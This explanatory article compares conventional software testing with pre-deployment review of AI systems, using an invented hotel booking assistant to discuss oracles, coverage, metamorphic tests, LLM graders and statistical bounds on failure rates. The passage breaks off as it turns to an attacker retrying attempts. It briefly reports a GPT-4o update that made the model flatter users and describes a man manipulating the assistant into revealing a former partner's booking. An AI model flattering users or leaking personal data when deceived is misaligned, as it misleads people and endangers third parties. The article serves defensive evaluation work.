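# Reviewing AI systems for misuse and unintended effects before release, compared with conventional software testing

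## What is checked before software is released, and what an AI review adds

A pre-deployment review is a structured examination of an AI system before it goes into use. It ends in a decision to release, restrict, delay or refuse the system. Part of the review is ordinary software testing, which compares what a program does with what it should do. The rest covers what that comparison can miss: how someone could abuse the system, what it may do that nobody intended, and who else could get hurt. The review takes most of its vocabulary from software testing, which is a much older practice.

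### Testing a refund calculator

A hotel might use a small function, meaning a piece of code that does one job, to calculate how much it owes a guest who cancels. The inputs are the price paid and the whole hours of notice before check-in, and the function returns an amount of money. Under its specification, the statement of what it must do, a guest who gives at least 48 hours' notice gets the full price back, a guest who gives at least 24 hours but less than 48 gets half, and a guest who gives less than 24 hours gets nothing.

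A test case sets out the inputs, the conditions under which the program runs and the result that should come out. For a room that cost $180, a tester might write these:

| Hours of notice | Expected refund |
| --- | --- |
| 72 | $180.00 |
| 48 | $180.00 |
| 47 | $90.00 |
| 24 | $90.00 |
| 23 | $0.00 |

The tester, or more often another program, feeds in each input and compares the answer with the right-hand column. Whatever decides if an output is right is the test oracle. In *SWEBOK v4*, the IEEE Computer Society's guide to software engineering, an oracle can be "any human or mechanical agent" that gives a verdict of pass or fail. For the refund calculator the oracle is trivial, since $90.00 is right and $89.99 is wrong. (For a paragraph of English it is anything but, which is one form of what testers call the oracle problem.)

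Testers have to choose which inputs to run, because running every possible input could take months or years even for a simple program. They choose values on and beside a boundary, like the hours in the table, because faults tend to collect there. Suppose the programmer typed "more than 48" where the specification has "48 or more". The refund is then wrong only when the notice is exactly 48 hours, and the guest gets $90 instead of $180. The other four tests pass. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basic syllabus of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, calls the programmer's slip an error, the faulty line of code a defect, and the wrong refund a failure.

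All five cases are unit tests, which check one component by itself. Integration tests check how components work together. The refund function may have no bugs and still pay the wrong amount because the booking database stores a Chicago hotel's check-in times in London time, while the function reads them as Chicago time. Every guest there then gets credit for six more hours of notice than they gave. No unit test would catch this, since each component works correctly by itself.

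System tests run the whole product, from the guest's click on "cancel" to the credit on the card, and testers usually check speed, security and reliability at this stage too. In acceptance tests, the intended users, here the reservations staff, try the product and judge whether it is ready for their work. In regression tests, the team reruns old tests after a change to see whether it broke something that used to work. If a programmer adds a discount for loyalty members, the five cases above should still return the same amounts.

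### Verification and validation

The refund calculator can pass all of these checks and still be wrong for the hotel. If a pipe bursts and the hotel cancels a booking three hours before check-in, the function returns $0.00, as the specification requires, and the guest loses both the room and the money.

Testers therefore distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specified requirements. Validation checks whether it meets the needs of users and other stakeholders in the setting where they will use it. The refund calculator passes verification but fails validation. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm phrased the distinction as two questions, which the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

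The burst-pipe defect is in the specification, so more tests against the same specification will never find it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted code review, therefore puts such defects in their own category. ISTQB calls the belief that verification will ensure a system's success the absence-of-defects fallacy. Conventional practice has remedies. People can read the specification critically before anyone writes code, which ISTQB counts as testing even though nothing runs. Acceptance tests also bring in people who know the work, such as a receptionist, who would probably spot the missing rule quickly.

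### How far conventional practice already goes

The best conventional work on critical software goes beyond checking fixed outputs, though writers on AI testing sometimes make the older practice sound narrower than it is. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), who work for the software consultancy Thoughtworks, write in *AI Assurance* that AI brings risks that traditional quality assurance "was never designed to address". Their description fits teams that only check fixed outputs.

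According to *SWEBOK v4*, security testing usually includes checks against misuse and abuse. In a penetration test, specialists hired by a company try to break into its systems. In threat modelling, engineers list who might attack a system, what the attackers would want and which route they might take, often before the code exists. ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* defines an "abuse case" as a scenario in which someone with malicious intent does harm. Where software can injure people, engineers carry out a hazard analysis to identify what accidents could happen and what could cause them. The US military has a standard for this work, MIL-STD-882E.

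Concern for bystanders also predates AI review. *Safety aspects* (2014) is a guide for people who write product standards, published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Its procedure for reducing risk begins with a list of likely users that includes "others affected by the product".

Conventional software tests and AI reviews can also share one checklist. The testing step in the US Defense Department's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* (RAI stands for responsible AI) covers unit and integration tests, adversarial attack, human error and malicious use. It recommends red teaming where applicable, with people or programs acting as adversaries to search for harmful behaviour. The step also includes updating impact assessments, which document whom a system affects and how.

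Software testing and AI review differ partly in degree. An aircraft maker would recognise most of the questions in an AI review, while the team behind a hotel's refund page may never have had to answer them. That is understandable, because an attacker can do very little with a function that takes in two numbers and returns one.

Traditional software and machine learning differ more deeply in how their behaviour is specified. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) explains that in traditional software, someone states the required behaviour, or the rules for computing it, and testers compare the program with that statement. In machine learning, developers choose data and a training objective, and the behaviour follows from those choices. Nobody writes down what the system should do in each situation, so Kroll and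 Berzins ask what one can validate or verify it against.

People can write requirements for an AI system, but these tend to differ from requirements for conventional software. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) mapped 262 papers on validating AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. They give "escalate appropriately" as an example of a goal. A tester cannot write that down as a fixed expected result, because what counts as appropriate depends on the case and on what happened earlier in it. Mirto and colleagues still regard unit, integration and regression tests as necessary, but hold that these tests cover only part of what a reviewer needs to know. They acknowledge that their account of classical testing is simplified.

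### A hotel assistant, and the model inside it

The following example, including its figures, is invented to illustrate the difference. A hotel group puts a booking assistant on its website. The assistant answers guests' questions, reads their bookings and issues refunds of up to $200 on its own, while staff handle larger refunds. It handles 50,000 conversations a month. The software company that developed the assistant and offers it to hotels is the provider. The hotel group, which uses the assistant in its own business, is the deployer.

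The assistant is built on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. The model only produces text, so on its own it cannot open a booking or move money. The system is what the provider and the hotel group have put around the model: the written instructions, the connection to the booking database, the payment tool, the $200 limit and the staff who take over harder cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science supported by more than 30 nations and international organisations, uses the word "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to a model.

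A fault that matters little in a model on its own can matter a great deal when the model is part of a system. If a hotel's model writes "I have refunded you $900" and has no payment tool, the guest is confused, but if it has a payment tool with no limit, the hotel may lose $900. The model's scores on public tests don't show whether that limit exists. Badagi and colleagues make a similar point about companies that treat a high benchmark score as a sign that a product is ready, noting that the benchmark did not use the company's data or rules.

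Conventional tests work well on parts of the assistant. The $200 limit is ordinary code, so a tester can request $200.00 and expect a payment, then request $200.01 and expect a refusal. Badagi and colleagues keep tests of this kind as the bottom layer of their scheme, but they point out that an agent can reach a correct answer by an incorrect route. Suppose the assistant opens the wrong guest's booking, which happens to have the same price and dates, and issues a correct refund of $90. A test that checks only the amount passes, even though the assistant has read a stranger's personal details.

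### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk. ISO/IEC define harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity.

In the hotel example, the assistant's access to bookings is a hazard, though it may exist for years without hurting anyone. A man might then pose as his former partner in the chat window and ask which hotel "my" booking is for. If the assistant tells him, ISO/IEC would call that a hazardous event, meaning one that can cause harm. The harm occurs if he goes to the hotel and attacks her. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the probability of harm depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm, for instance by having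 the system alert the front desk.

At 50,000 conversations a month, if the assistant disclosed a booking to the wrong person in one conversation out of 10,000, there would be five disclosures a month. Wrong refunds might be a hundred times as common, at 500 a month, but the limit caps each loss at $200. The disclosures are probably the greater concern, which a reviewer who looked only at frequency would miss.

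The ISO/IEC definition of harm is too narrow for most AI reviews. If the man learns where his former partner is staying and does nothing with the information, she suffers no injury or property damage, but most people would say something bad had happened to her. The same is true of a guest who gets a smaller refund than others because she writes poor English. A review of the assistant must also count loss of privacy and unfair treatment as harms.

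Misuse is using a system with the intent to cause harm or break the rules of its use. The man in the chat window is misusing the assistant, and so is a guest who invents a broken shower to get $200. ISO/IEC and the EU's AI Act also use the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for use that the supplier did not intend but that anyone could predict from ordinary human behaviour. This need not involve bad intentions. For example, a guest might paste a medical report into the chat to support a request for a late check-out.

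An unintended effect is a consequence that neither the developer nor the user aimed at. The term is broader than "malfunction" because it includes consequences that follow when everything works as designed. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the field differently, into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals.) Suppose the assistant issues refunds for dirty rooms quickly and correctly, and a manager starts counting them by floor and cuts the hours of the cleaners whose floors have the most. No test of the assistant would have shown a fault.

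Those cleaners are third parties, people affected by a system they neither use nor operate. The woman whose booking the man asked about is also a third party. She may never have used the assistant, and she would not appear in any survey of user satisfaction.

### The order of a review

Reviewers begin by describing what the system is for, what it can read and do, and who will use it. They then ask about malicious use, unintended effects and harm to third parties. They gather evidence on each, rate the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and decide whether to release the system. Someone has to keep monitoring the system after release, because AI systems often perform well in evaluations before deployment and worse in real conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this difference the "evaluation gap".

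## Which software-testing methods carry over to AI systems

Six properties make the refund calculator easy to test. Someone wrote down what it must do. Every input has a known right answer, and the function returns the same answer each time. A tester can measure how much of the code the tests have run. Each part works or fails by itself, and a change to one line rarely affects unrelated behaviour. The hotel assistant's payment tool and booking database still have these properties. The language model lacks all six to some degree, and most of the newer testing methods compensate for the lack of one of them.

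### A specification and a right answer

*Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) points out that a fault can lie in a model's training data as well as in its code, because the model gets its logic from that data. If a provider trains an assistant on old chats in which staff quoted last year's breakfast price, the assistant may quote that price too, and a programmer who reads the code will find nothing wrong.

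For some models, labelled examples serve as the specification. For example, a developer collects photographs, each labelled with the object it shows, trains the model on most of them and tests it on the rest. The labels are then the test oracle, and they can be wrong. Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, ran four well-known image models on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. For 2,269 of the photographs, none of the models had the official label among its five best guesses. Some of these were probably ordinary mistakes by the models, but the labels also had faults. They treated "laptop" and "notebook" as different objects, and each photograph had only one label even if it showed several things.

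Testers of an assistant that writes free text usually have no labelled correct answers to compare its output with. The software engineer Elaine Weyuker described this difficulty in a 1982 paper on "non-testable" programs. People write some programs because they don't know the answer, so they have nothing to check the output against. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. They found 694 publications on oracles and related topics from 1978 to 2012. When testers have no specification, earlier version or known relationship to check the output against, a person has to read and judge it, which is slow and expensive.

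An automatic oracle can pass a wrong answer or fail a right one. Suppose a hotel accepts dogs for $30 a night and a guest asks if she can bring hers. A tester writes a rule that passes any answer containing "$30". The rule passes "Dogs stay free, and parking is $30", which is false, and fails "Yes, for thirty dollars a night", which is right. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner calls the first mistake a miss and the second a false alarm, and treats an oracle as a fallible aid to the tester's decision. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it passes is right and complete if it passes everything that is right, but in general no oracle is both.

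Open-ended language makes both mistakes more likely. There are thousands of good ways to answer the question about the dog, and Badagi and colleagues note that bad answers can look just as plausible. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that what counts as acceptable also depends on who is asking. The guest wants to know the fee, while a receptionist may want to know which rooms allow dogs. Testers also get less help from crashes, which Barr and colleagues count as an implicit oracle. Conventional programs often reveal a fault by crashing, but an assistant that invents a free airport shuttle doesn't crash.

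### The same output for the same input

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a guest asks the assistant the same question twice, the wording of the answer may differ, and sometimes the decision will too. The assistant may refund her on Monday and send her to the front desk on Tuesday, so passing a test once shows only that it can respond correctly.

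One could object that the difficulty of testing software whose output varies is overrated. Developers can make an AI system always choose the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Ordinary programs vary too, for instance when several processes run at once and finish in a different order. Software teams have long dealt with "flaky" tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which presents a framework for testing AI agents, cites research that attributes 2–16% of test failures in large software projects to flakiness.

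Engineers can make a model's output repeatable, although turning off random sampling may not be enough. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling off and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because the server's rounding depended on how many requests it was processing together. After they rewrote the calculations responsible, all 1,000 answers were identical.

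A repeatable answer can still be wrong. The assistant may give the right answer every time to "Can I cancel?" and the wrong one every time to "can i cancel pls", because language models are sensitive to small changes in phrasing. And if the live assistant uses the random draw, tests with the draw off examine a version that guests never use. Random variation adds work because testers have to repeat runs, but the missing oracle and the sensitivity to wording are harder problems and would remain without it. Badagi and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the case when they call the probabilistic nature of AI systems the central fact that demands a new approach to testing.

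### Coverage as a measure of completeness

Testers of conventional code often measure coverage, the share of the program that their tests have run. The refund function has three branches, for a full refund, a half refund and no refund. If no test gives less than 24 hours' notice, the third branch never runs, and the tester can see from the coverage that it is untested. Even full coverage doesn't prove that the code is correct.

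This tells a tester little about a neural network, since almost every input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed neuron coverage. A neuron is one of the network's small calculating units, and the number it outputs is its activation. For a set of test inputs and a chosen threshold:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds the threshold on at least one test input) ÷ (all neurons)

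In *DeepXplore*'s trials, a standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

Other researchers then proposed finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes k-multisection coverage, in which a tester records each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data, divides that range into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts activations outside that range. Usman, Sun and colleagues built a tool that calculates six such measures, including one they adapted from a criterion for aircraft software (*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, 2022).

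Researchers disagree about how much these coverage figures mean. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still starts from the analogy with code, where running more statements makes a test more likely to hit a faulty one. But a programmer writes each branch of code for a reason, so a branch that never runs during testing is a rule nobody has checked. A neuron seldom corresponds to one rule, and a tester can't judge from its activation whether the output was right. Marijan and Gotlieb report that it is easy to find a test set with full neuron coverage, even for a network that trivial changes to an image can still fool. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title. If the hotel group reaches the model only over the internet, it can't use these measures anyway,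 because it can't see the neurons.

For agents, Bhardwaj counts visible behaviour instead, such as which tools the tests triggered and which sequences of steps occurred. Nobody knows how many sequences are possible, so Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. The estimated total is d + f₁²/(2f₂), where d is the number of different sequences seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If the assistant's tests produce 40 different sequences, with 12 seen once and 6 seen twice, the estimated total is 40 + 144/12 = 52, and estimated coverage is 40/52, or about 77%.

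From such a count, the hotel group could learn that no test has triggered the handover to staff. It is still unknown whether tests with higher coverage of this kind find more faults, because Bhardwaj's experiments included no deliberately introduced faults. Huo and colleagues conclude that there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough.

### Separate parts and local changes

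Unit testing depends on being able to learn something useful from one part by itself. According to *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), this is harder with machine learning because poor accuracy often comes from a combination of the training data, the learning program and the software library beneath it. These problems tend to appear only when someone tests the whole system.

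The assistant could fail this way when a guest with bookings in Chicago and Boston asks about parking. The search tool correctly finds both hotels' parking pages, and the model writes a clear, accurate summary of any page a tester gives it. Together, they produce an answer with the Chicago price and the Boston address. The team still needs the separate tests to help find which part to fix, but it also needs end-to-end tests that run a whole conversation. Huo and colleagues recommend that these also check what the agent changed. After a cancellation, for example, a test can check that the database shows exactly one refund of $90 and no changes to any other booking.

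Regression testing depends on two assumptions, that a small change has small effects and that the previous version can serve as the oracle for everything that should stay the same. Both hold for the refund function. But retraining a model can change its behaviour anywhere, and adding a sentence to its written instructions can alter answers on unrelated subjects. The tester can't just compare the new text with the old, because most of the wording will differ for harmless reasons.

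Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, warns that a new model with a better overall score may do worse on particular types of input. Suppose the old assistant passes 900 of 1,000 test conversations and the new one passes 920. The new one may have fixed 70 failures and introduced 50, and all 50 may be in conversations with guests who write in Spanish. The team therefore has to compare the versions conversation by conversation and keep a hand-picked set of cases that every version must pass.

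The model can also change without any action by the hotel group. Badagi and colleagues note that a cloud provider can quietly update a model and alter an application's behaviour across all of its prompts, and they recommend rerunning the tests continuously as well as at release. If the model's developer offers dated versions, the hotel group can stay on the old one until the new one passes the tests. The developer's own checks may not be enough, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

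### Testing without a known answer

In metamorphic testing, the tester checks a relationship between two outputs without needing to know the correct value of either. In an example from Barr and colleagues, the tester may not know the value of e^0.3 but knows that e^0.3 times e^−0.3 must equal 1, so a program that returns two numbers with any other product has a fault.

To test the assistant, a tester could send a message from Emily, who wants to cancel a $180 room 30 hours before check-in, and note the refund the assistant offers. The tester then changes only the name, to Fatima, and sends the message again. The refund should be the same. If it isn't, there is a fault, which the tester can detect without having read the refund policy. Other changes should move the answer in a known direction. For example, a guest who gives more notice should never get a smaller refund.

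The random draw complicates the comparison because two runs can differ by chance. Barr and colleagues describe a statistical version for such systems. The tester sends each message 100 times and compares the rates. If Emily gets the refund 94 times and Fatima 81 times, chance is an unlikely explanation. Metamorphic tests can still miss errors. If the assistant offers both women $180 instead of $90, the test passes. People also have to think of the relationships to test, which Marijan and Gotlieb call laborious for systems with many possible inputs.

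Differential testing compares how separate systems respond to the same input. The hotel group could put 500 guest questions to its assistant and to a model from another company, give both the same policy pages, and have staff read only the conversations where the two disagree. This saves a lot of reading, but it misses errors that the systems share, which are probably common because language models learn from much of the same text. For refunds, it is better to compare the assistant's offer with the refund calculator, which gives a known right answer.

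Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) organised such checks into a behavioural test suite called CheckList, in *Beyond Accuracy*. It has three kinds of test, which would look like this for the hotel:

| Kind of test | Message to the assistant | What should happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum functionality | "What time is check-in?" | It gives the hotel's check-in time |
| Invariance | The same cancellation from a guest with another name | The refund stays the same |
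| Directional expectation | The same cancellation with more notice | The refund stays the same or rises |

The last two are metamorphic tests under other names. In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those who didn't and found almost three times as many bugs. The models of the time mostly chose from a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative", so a program could easily check the results. The method still works for checking the assistant's amounts and actions, but a fixed rule can't determine whether a summary of the cancellation policy is faithful or an apology is polite.

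Many teams give that job to a second language model, with written criteria for a good answer. These graders make mistakes too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 which of two chatbot answers was better. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other, but it tended to favour longer answers, and its choice could depend on which answer came first. Newer graders may do better, but accuracy on one task is weak evidence of accuracy on another, so the hotel group should have staff grade a sample of its own conversations and compare their grades with the model's.

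Grader errors matter most when the team compares two versions. Suppose a grader passes 95% of the assistant's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the reported pass rate is 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 20% = 87.5%. If an update cuts the assistant's true rate to 80%, the reported rate is 80%. The reported rate falls by only 7.5 points when the true rate falls by 10, so the decline is harder to detect. Bhardwaj recommends using fixed rules wherever they are adequate, and averaging several runs of the grader where they aren't. Averaging reduces the random part of the error but leaves any consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

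### Repeated runs and a pass rule

Because one run proves little, Bhardwaj runs each test many times. The team first sets a minimum success rate, such as 85%, then calculates a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true success rates that fit the results. The assistant passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the team needs more runs or a person's decision.

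If the assistant succeeds in 45 out of 50 runs, the observed rate is 90%, but the interval goes from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. A result of 90 out of 100 is also inconclusive. With 180 out of 200, the interval starts just above 85% and the assistant passes. The rule suits faults that the hotel can tolerate occasionally, such as a poor restaurant recommendation. An 85% success rate at keeping strangers out of a guest's booking would be unacceptable, and the number of runs without a failure required for such a case must be calculated separately.

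Comparing two versions takes more runs. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 80% takes about 100 runs, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall. That is about right if the team already knows the old version's exact success rate. If it has to measure both versions, *AgentAssay*'s own formula gives about 215 runs of each, or about 410 with the imperfect grader above.

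Early stopping can reduce the cost of testing. After each run, the team calculates how much better the results fit an unchanged pass rate of 90% than a reduced rate of 80%, or the reverse, and stops once the evidence for either is strong enough. By the standard formula, this takes about 54 runs on average when the rate is still 90%. Bhardwaj's tests stopped after an average of 22 runs instead of 100, but the agents had passed every run. The tests therefore showed that early stopping saves money on agents that work, but they did not measure how well it detects an agent that has got worse.

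Bhardwaj also compares "fingerprints" of an agent's behaviour, which record features such as tool use, answer length and cost. *AgentAssay* reports that these detected changes 86% of the time in one place and 79% in another, while pass rates detected none because every run passed. A change in the fingerprint may be worth investigating, but it might only mean that the agent has started to write shorter answers.

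Testing costs vary widely. Bhardwaj estimates that running 50 test scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if each run of a complex agent costs $5 to $15. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 runs used simple tasks and cost $227 in total, about three cents each. A team with many scenarios must also allow for false alarms. At a 5% error rate, 50 scenarios will produce two or three false alarms on average even if nothing has changed, so Bhardwaj applies a stricter standard to each result when there are many.

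### Equal scores and different behaviour

Two models can pass the same tests equally often and still behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this underspecification. Many rules usually fit the training data equally well, and chance, such as the random numbers that training starts from, can decide which one a model learns. Testing on data from the same source doesn't show which one it learned. The researchers trained a model to detect eye disease, then repeated the training several times, changing only the random starting point. The resulting models did about equally well on images from camera types in the training data, but their results varied much more on images from a type that was not.

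In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the standard test varied only from 83.6% to 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

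More recent agents also differ in ways a pass rate doesn't measure. In Bhardwaj's 2026 comparison, every model passed every run, but Mistral Large 3 wrote about five times as much as Llama 4 Maverick on the same kinds of task. That difference may be harmless, but the pass rate would not have shown a harmful one either. If the hotel group has to choose between two models that both pass 92% of its test conversations, it should try them on cases those conversations leave out, such as a guest who writes in Portuguese or two bookings under the same name.

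## What a clean test record proves

Suppose the hotel group runs 3,000 test conversations, and the assistant never reveals a booking to the wrong person. The assistant will go on to handle 50,000 real conversations a month. A fault that appears once in 5,000 conversations would more likely than not be missed in the tests, yet it would cause about ten disclosures a month. The hotel group can use the clean result to calculate how high the real fault rate could be.

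### The rule of three

Let p be the failure rate, here the chance that one conversation ends in a disclosure. The chance that a conversation passes is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent conversations all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the more surprising a clean record would be. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set the chance of a clean record at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. After n clean tests, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their keyhole operations had no complications.

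The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, at least 95% of such test series would contain a failure. It is not the probability that the assistant is safe.

| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Disclosures in 50,000 conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 |

After 3,000 clean tests, there could still be up to about 50 disclosures a month, and ruling out more than one takes about 150,000 clean tests. Those would cost $4,500 at three cents a run, the price of Bhardwaj's simple tasks, or $750,000 at $5 a run. If staff had to read every conversation, at two minutes each, they would need 5,000 hours.

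These figures are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues against dismissing safety tests as close to worthless, because a clean record can be strong evidence about common failures. AdvBench, a widely used public test set, has 520 prompts. A system that fails on 1% of prompts would have about a 0.5% chance of passing a test of that size, and one that fails half as often would have about a 7% chance. A clean result is therefore almost 14 times as likely from the safer system. If the failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances of a clean result are 59% and 77%, so it is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer system.

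### What counts as one test

The formula assumes that tests are independent, but test conversations often resemble each other. A tester might write 300 cancellation requests and make ten versions of each by changing the name, the city and the date. If the assistant handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly, so the 3,000 conversations provide less evidence than 3,000 unrelated ones would.

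Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics. If each group has m similar tests and the correlation within a group is ρ, the tester divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten tests in each group and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 3,000 tests then count as about 1,580, and the limit rises from 50 disclosures a month to about 95. The correction is approximate, but a clean record on similar tests is weaker evidence than a clean record on the same number of independent tests.

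In the extreme case, the hotel group repeats the same conversations. If it runs 30 conversations 100 times each, it gets 3,000 results but learns about only 30 situations. Running each conversation only once can miss a fault, though, because the model's responses vary randomly. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by running each prompt 20 times with different random settings and treating the majority result as correct. A single run gave the wrong verdict on about 7.5% of prompts, and three runs on about 5%.

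The formula also holds only if the tester notices every failure. Suppose the hotel group uses the automatic grader from the previous section, which passes 20% of wrong answers. It would catch only 80% of failures, so the limit rises to 3/(0.8n), or just over 60 disclosures a month after 3,000 clean tests.

### Tests drawn from real use

The most important assumption is that the tests resemble real use, with each kind of conversation as common in the tests as it will be after release. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Neither tester made a mistake, but in Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%.

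The software engineer John Musa used the term "operational profile" for a list of what users do with a system and how often they do each thing. For the hotel assistant, the list might start with common questions about parking and breakfast and end with rare requests, such as a widow asking to cancel her late husband's booking.

Suppose that 5% of real conversations, or 2,500 a month, involve someone who asks about a booking without being able to prove that it is theirs, and that wrongful disclosures can only happen in these. The number of such conversations among the 3,000 tests then matters more than the total:

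| Tests of this kind, all clean | Highest plausible failure rate | Disclosures a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 5% | 125 |
| 150 (the real share) | 2% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.5 |

A team that knows the operational profile can therefore test dangerous conversations more often than they occur in real use, then weight the results by how common each kind is. Wiesbrock's two testers could have reached 90.7% with the same weighting. But nobody knows the profile of a new product exactly. Old chats between guests and staff are a good start, although people may write differently to a machine.

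The hotel group can also change the conditions the assistant has to handle. An operational design domain is a statement of the conditions (users, inputs, settings, permissions) for which the developers designed and tested a system. The term comes from automated driving, where the domain might be motorways in dry weather. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes using it for AI in general, arguing that nobody can properly assess the risk of a general-purpose model without such limits because such a model has too many possible uses.

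For the assistant, the domain might cover guests who have logged in, write in English or Spanish, and ask about their own booking. If the database returns only the logged-in guest's bookings, the man who poses as his former partner can't get hers by persuading the assistant; he needs her password. Her privacy then depends on ordinary code, which a tester can check with a few cases, rather than on the model's behaviour. The hotel group could also start with one hotel that has 1,000 conversations a month. With the same 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound would then be about one disclosure a month instead of 50.

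A narrower domain helps only if something enforces it. Even with a written instruction to answer only in English or Spanish, the assistant may well reply to a guest who writes in Portuguese. The clean record would not cover that conversation, so either the system has to detect the language and pass the guest to staff, or the team has to test Portuguese as well.

### The limits for ordinary software

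Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers systems such as flight controls, where the target might be a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would still be about 114 years, and a reliable estimate would require more than one failure.

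Fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli looked at an experiment in which programmers removed six bugs from a program, one after another, and its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the flight-control target after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years of testing, because the bugs that remain rarely cause failures.

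Repairs also restart the count for anyone using the rule of three. If the assistant fails test 2,001 and the team rewrites its instructions, the 2,000 earlier passes belong to a different version. They are still useful, but the team can't simply add them to the new version's passes.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its numerical targets. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

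A hotel assistant is easier to test than a flight controller in one respect, because its provider can run thousands of conversations in parallel overnight. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system may be testable even to very high standards if it receives few inputs and testers can run it much faster than real time. Testers still need a way to tell whether each answer is correct, which is called the oracle problem, and Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer often takes longer than running the program.

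### An attacker who can try again

An attacker doesn't send a typical sample of messages. He looks for the ones that work, and if an attempt fails he can make another. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

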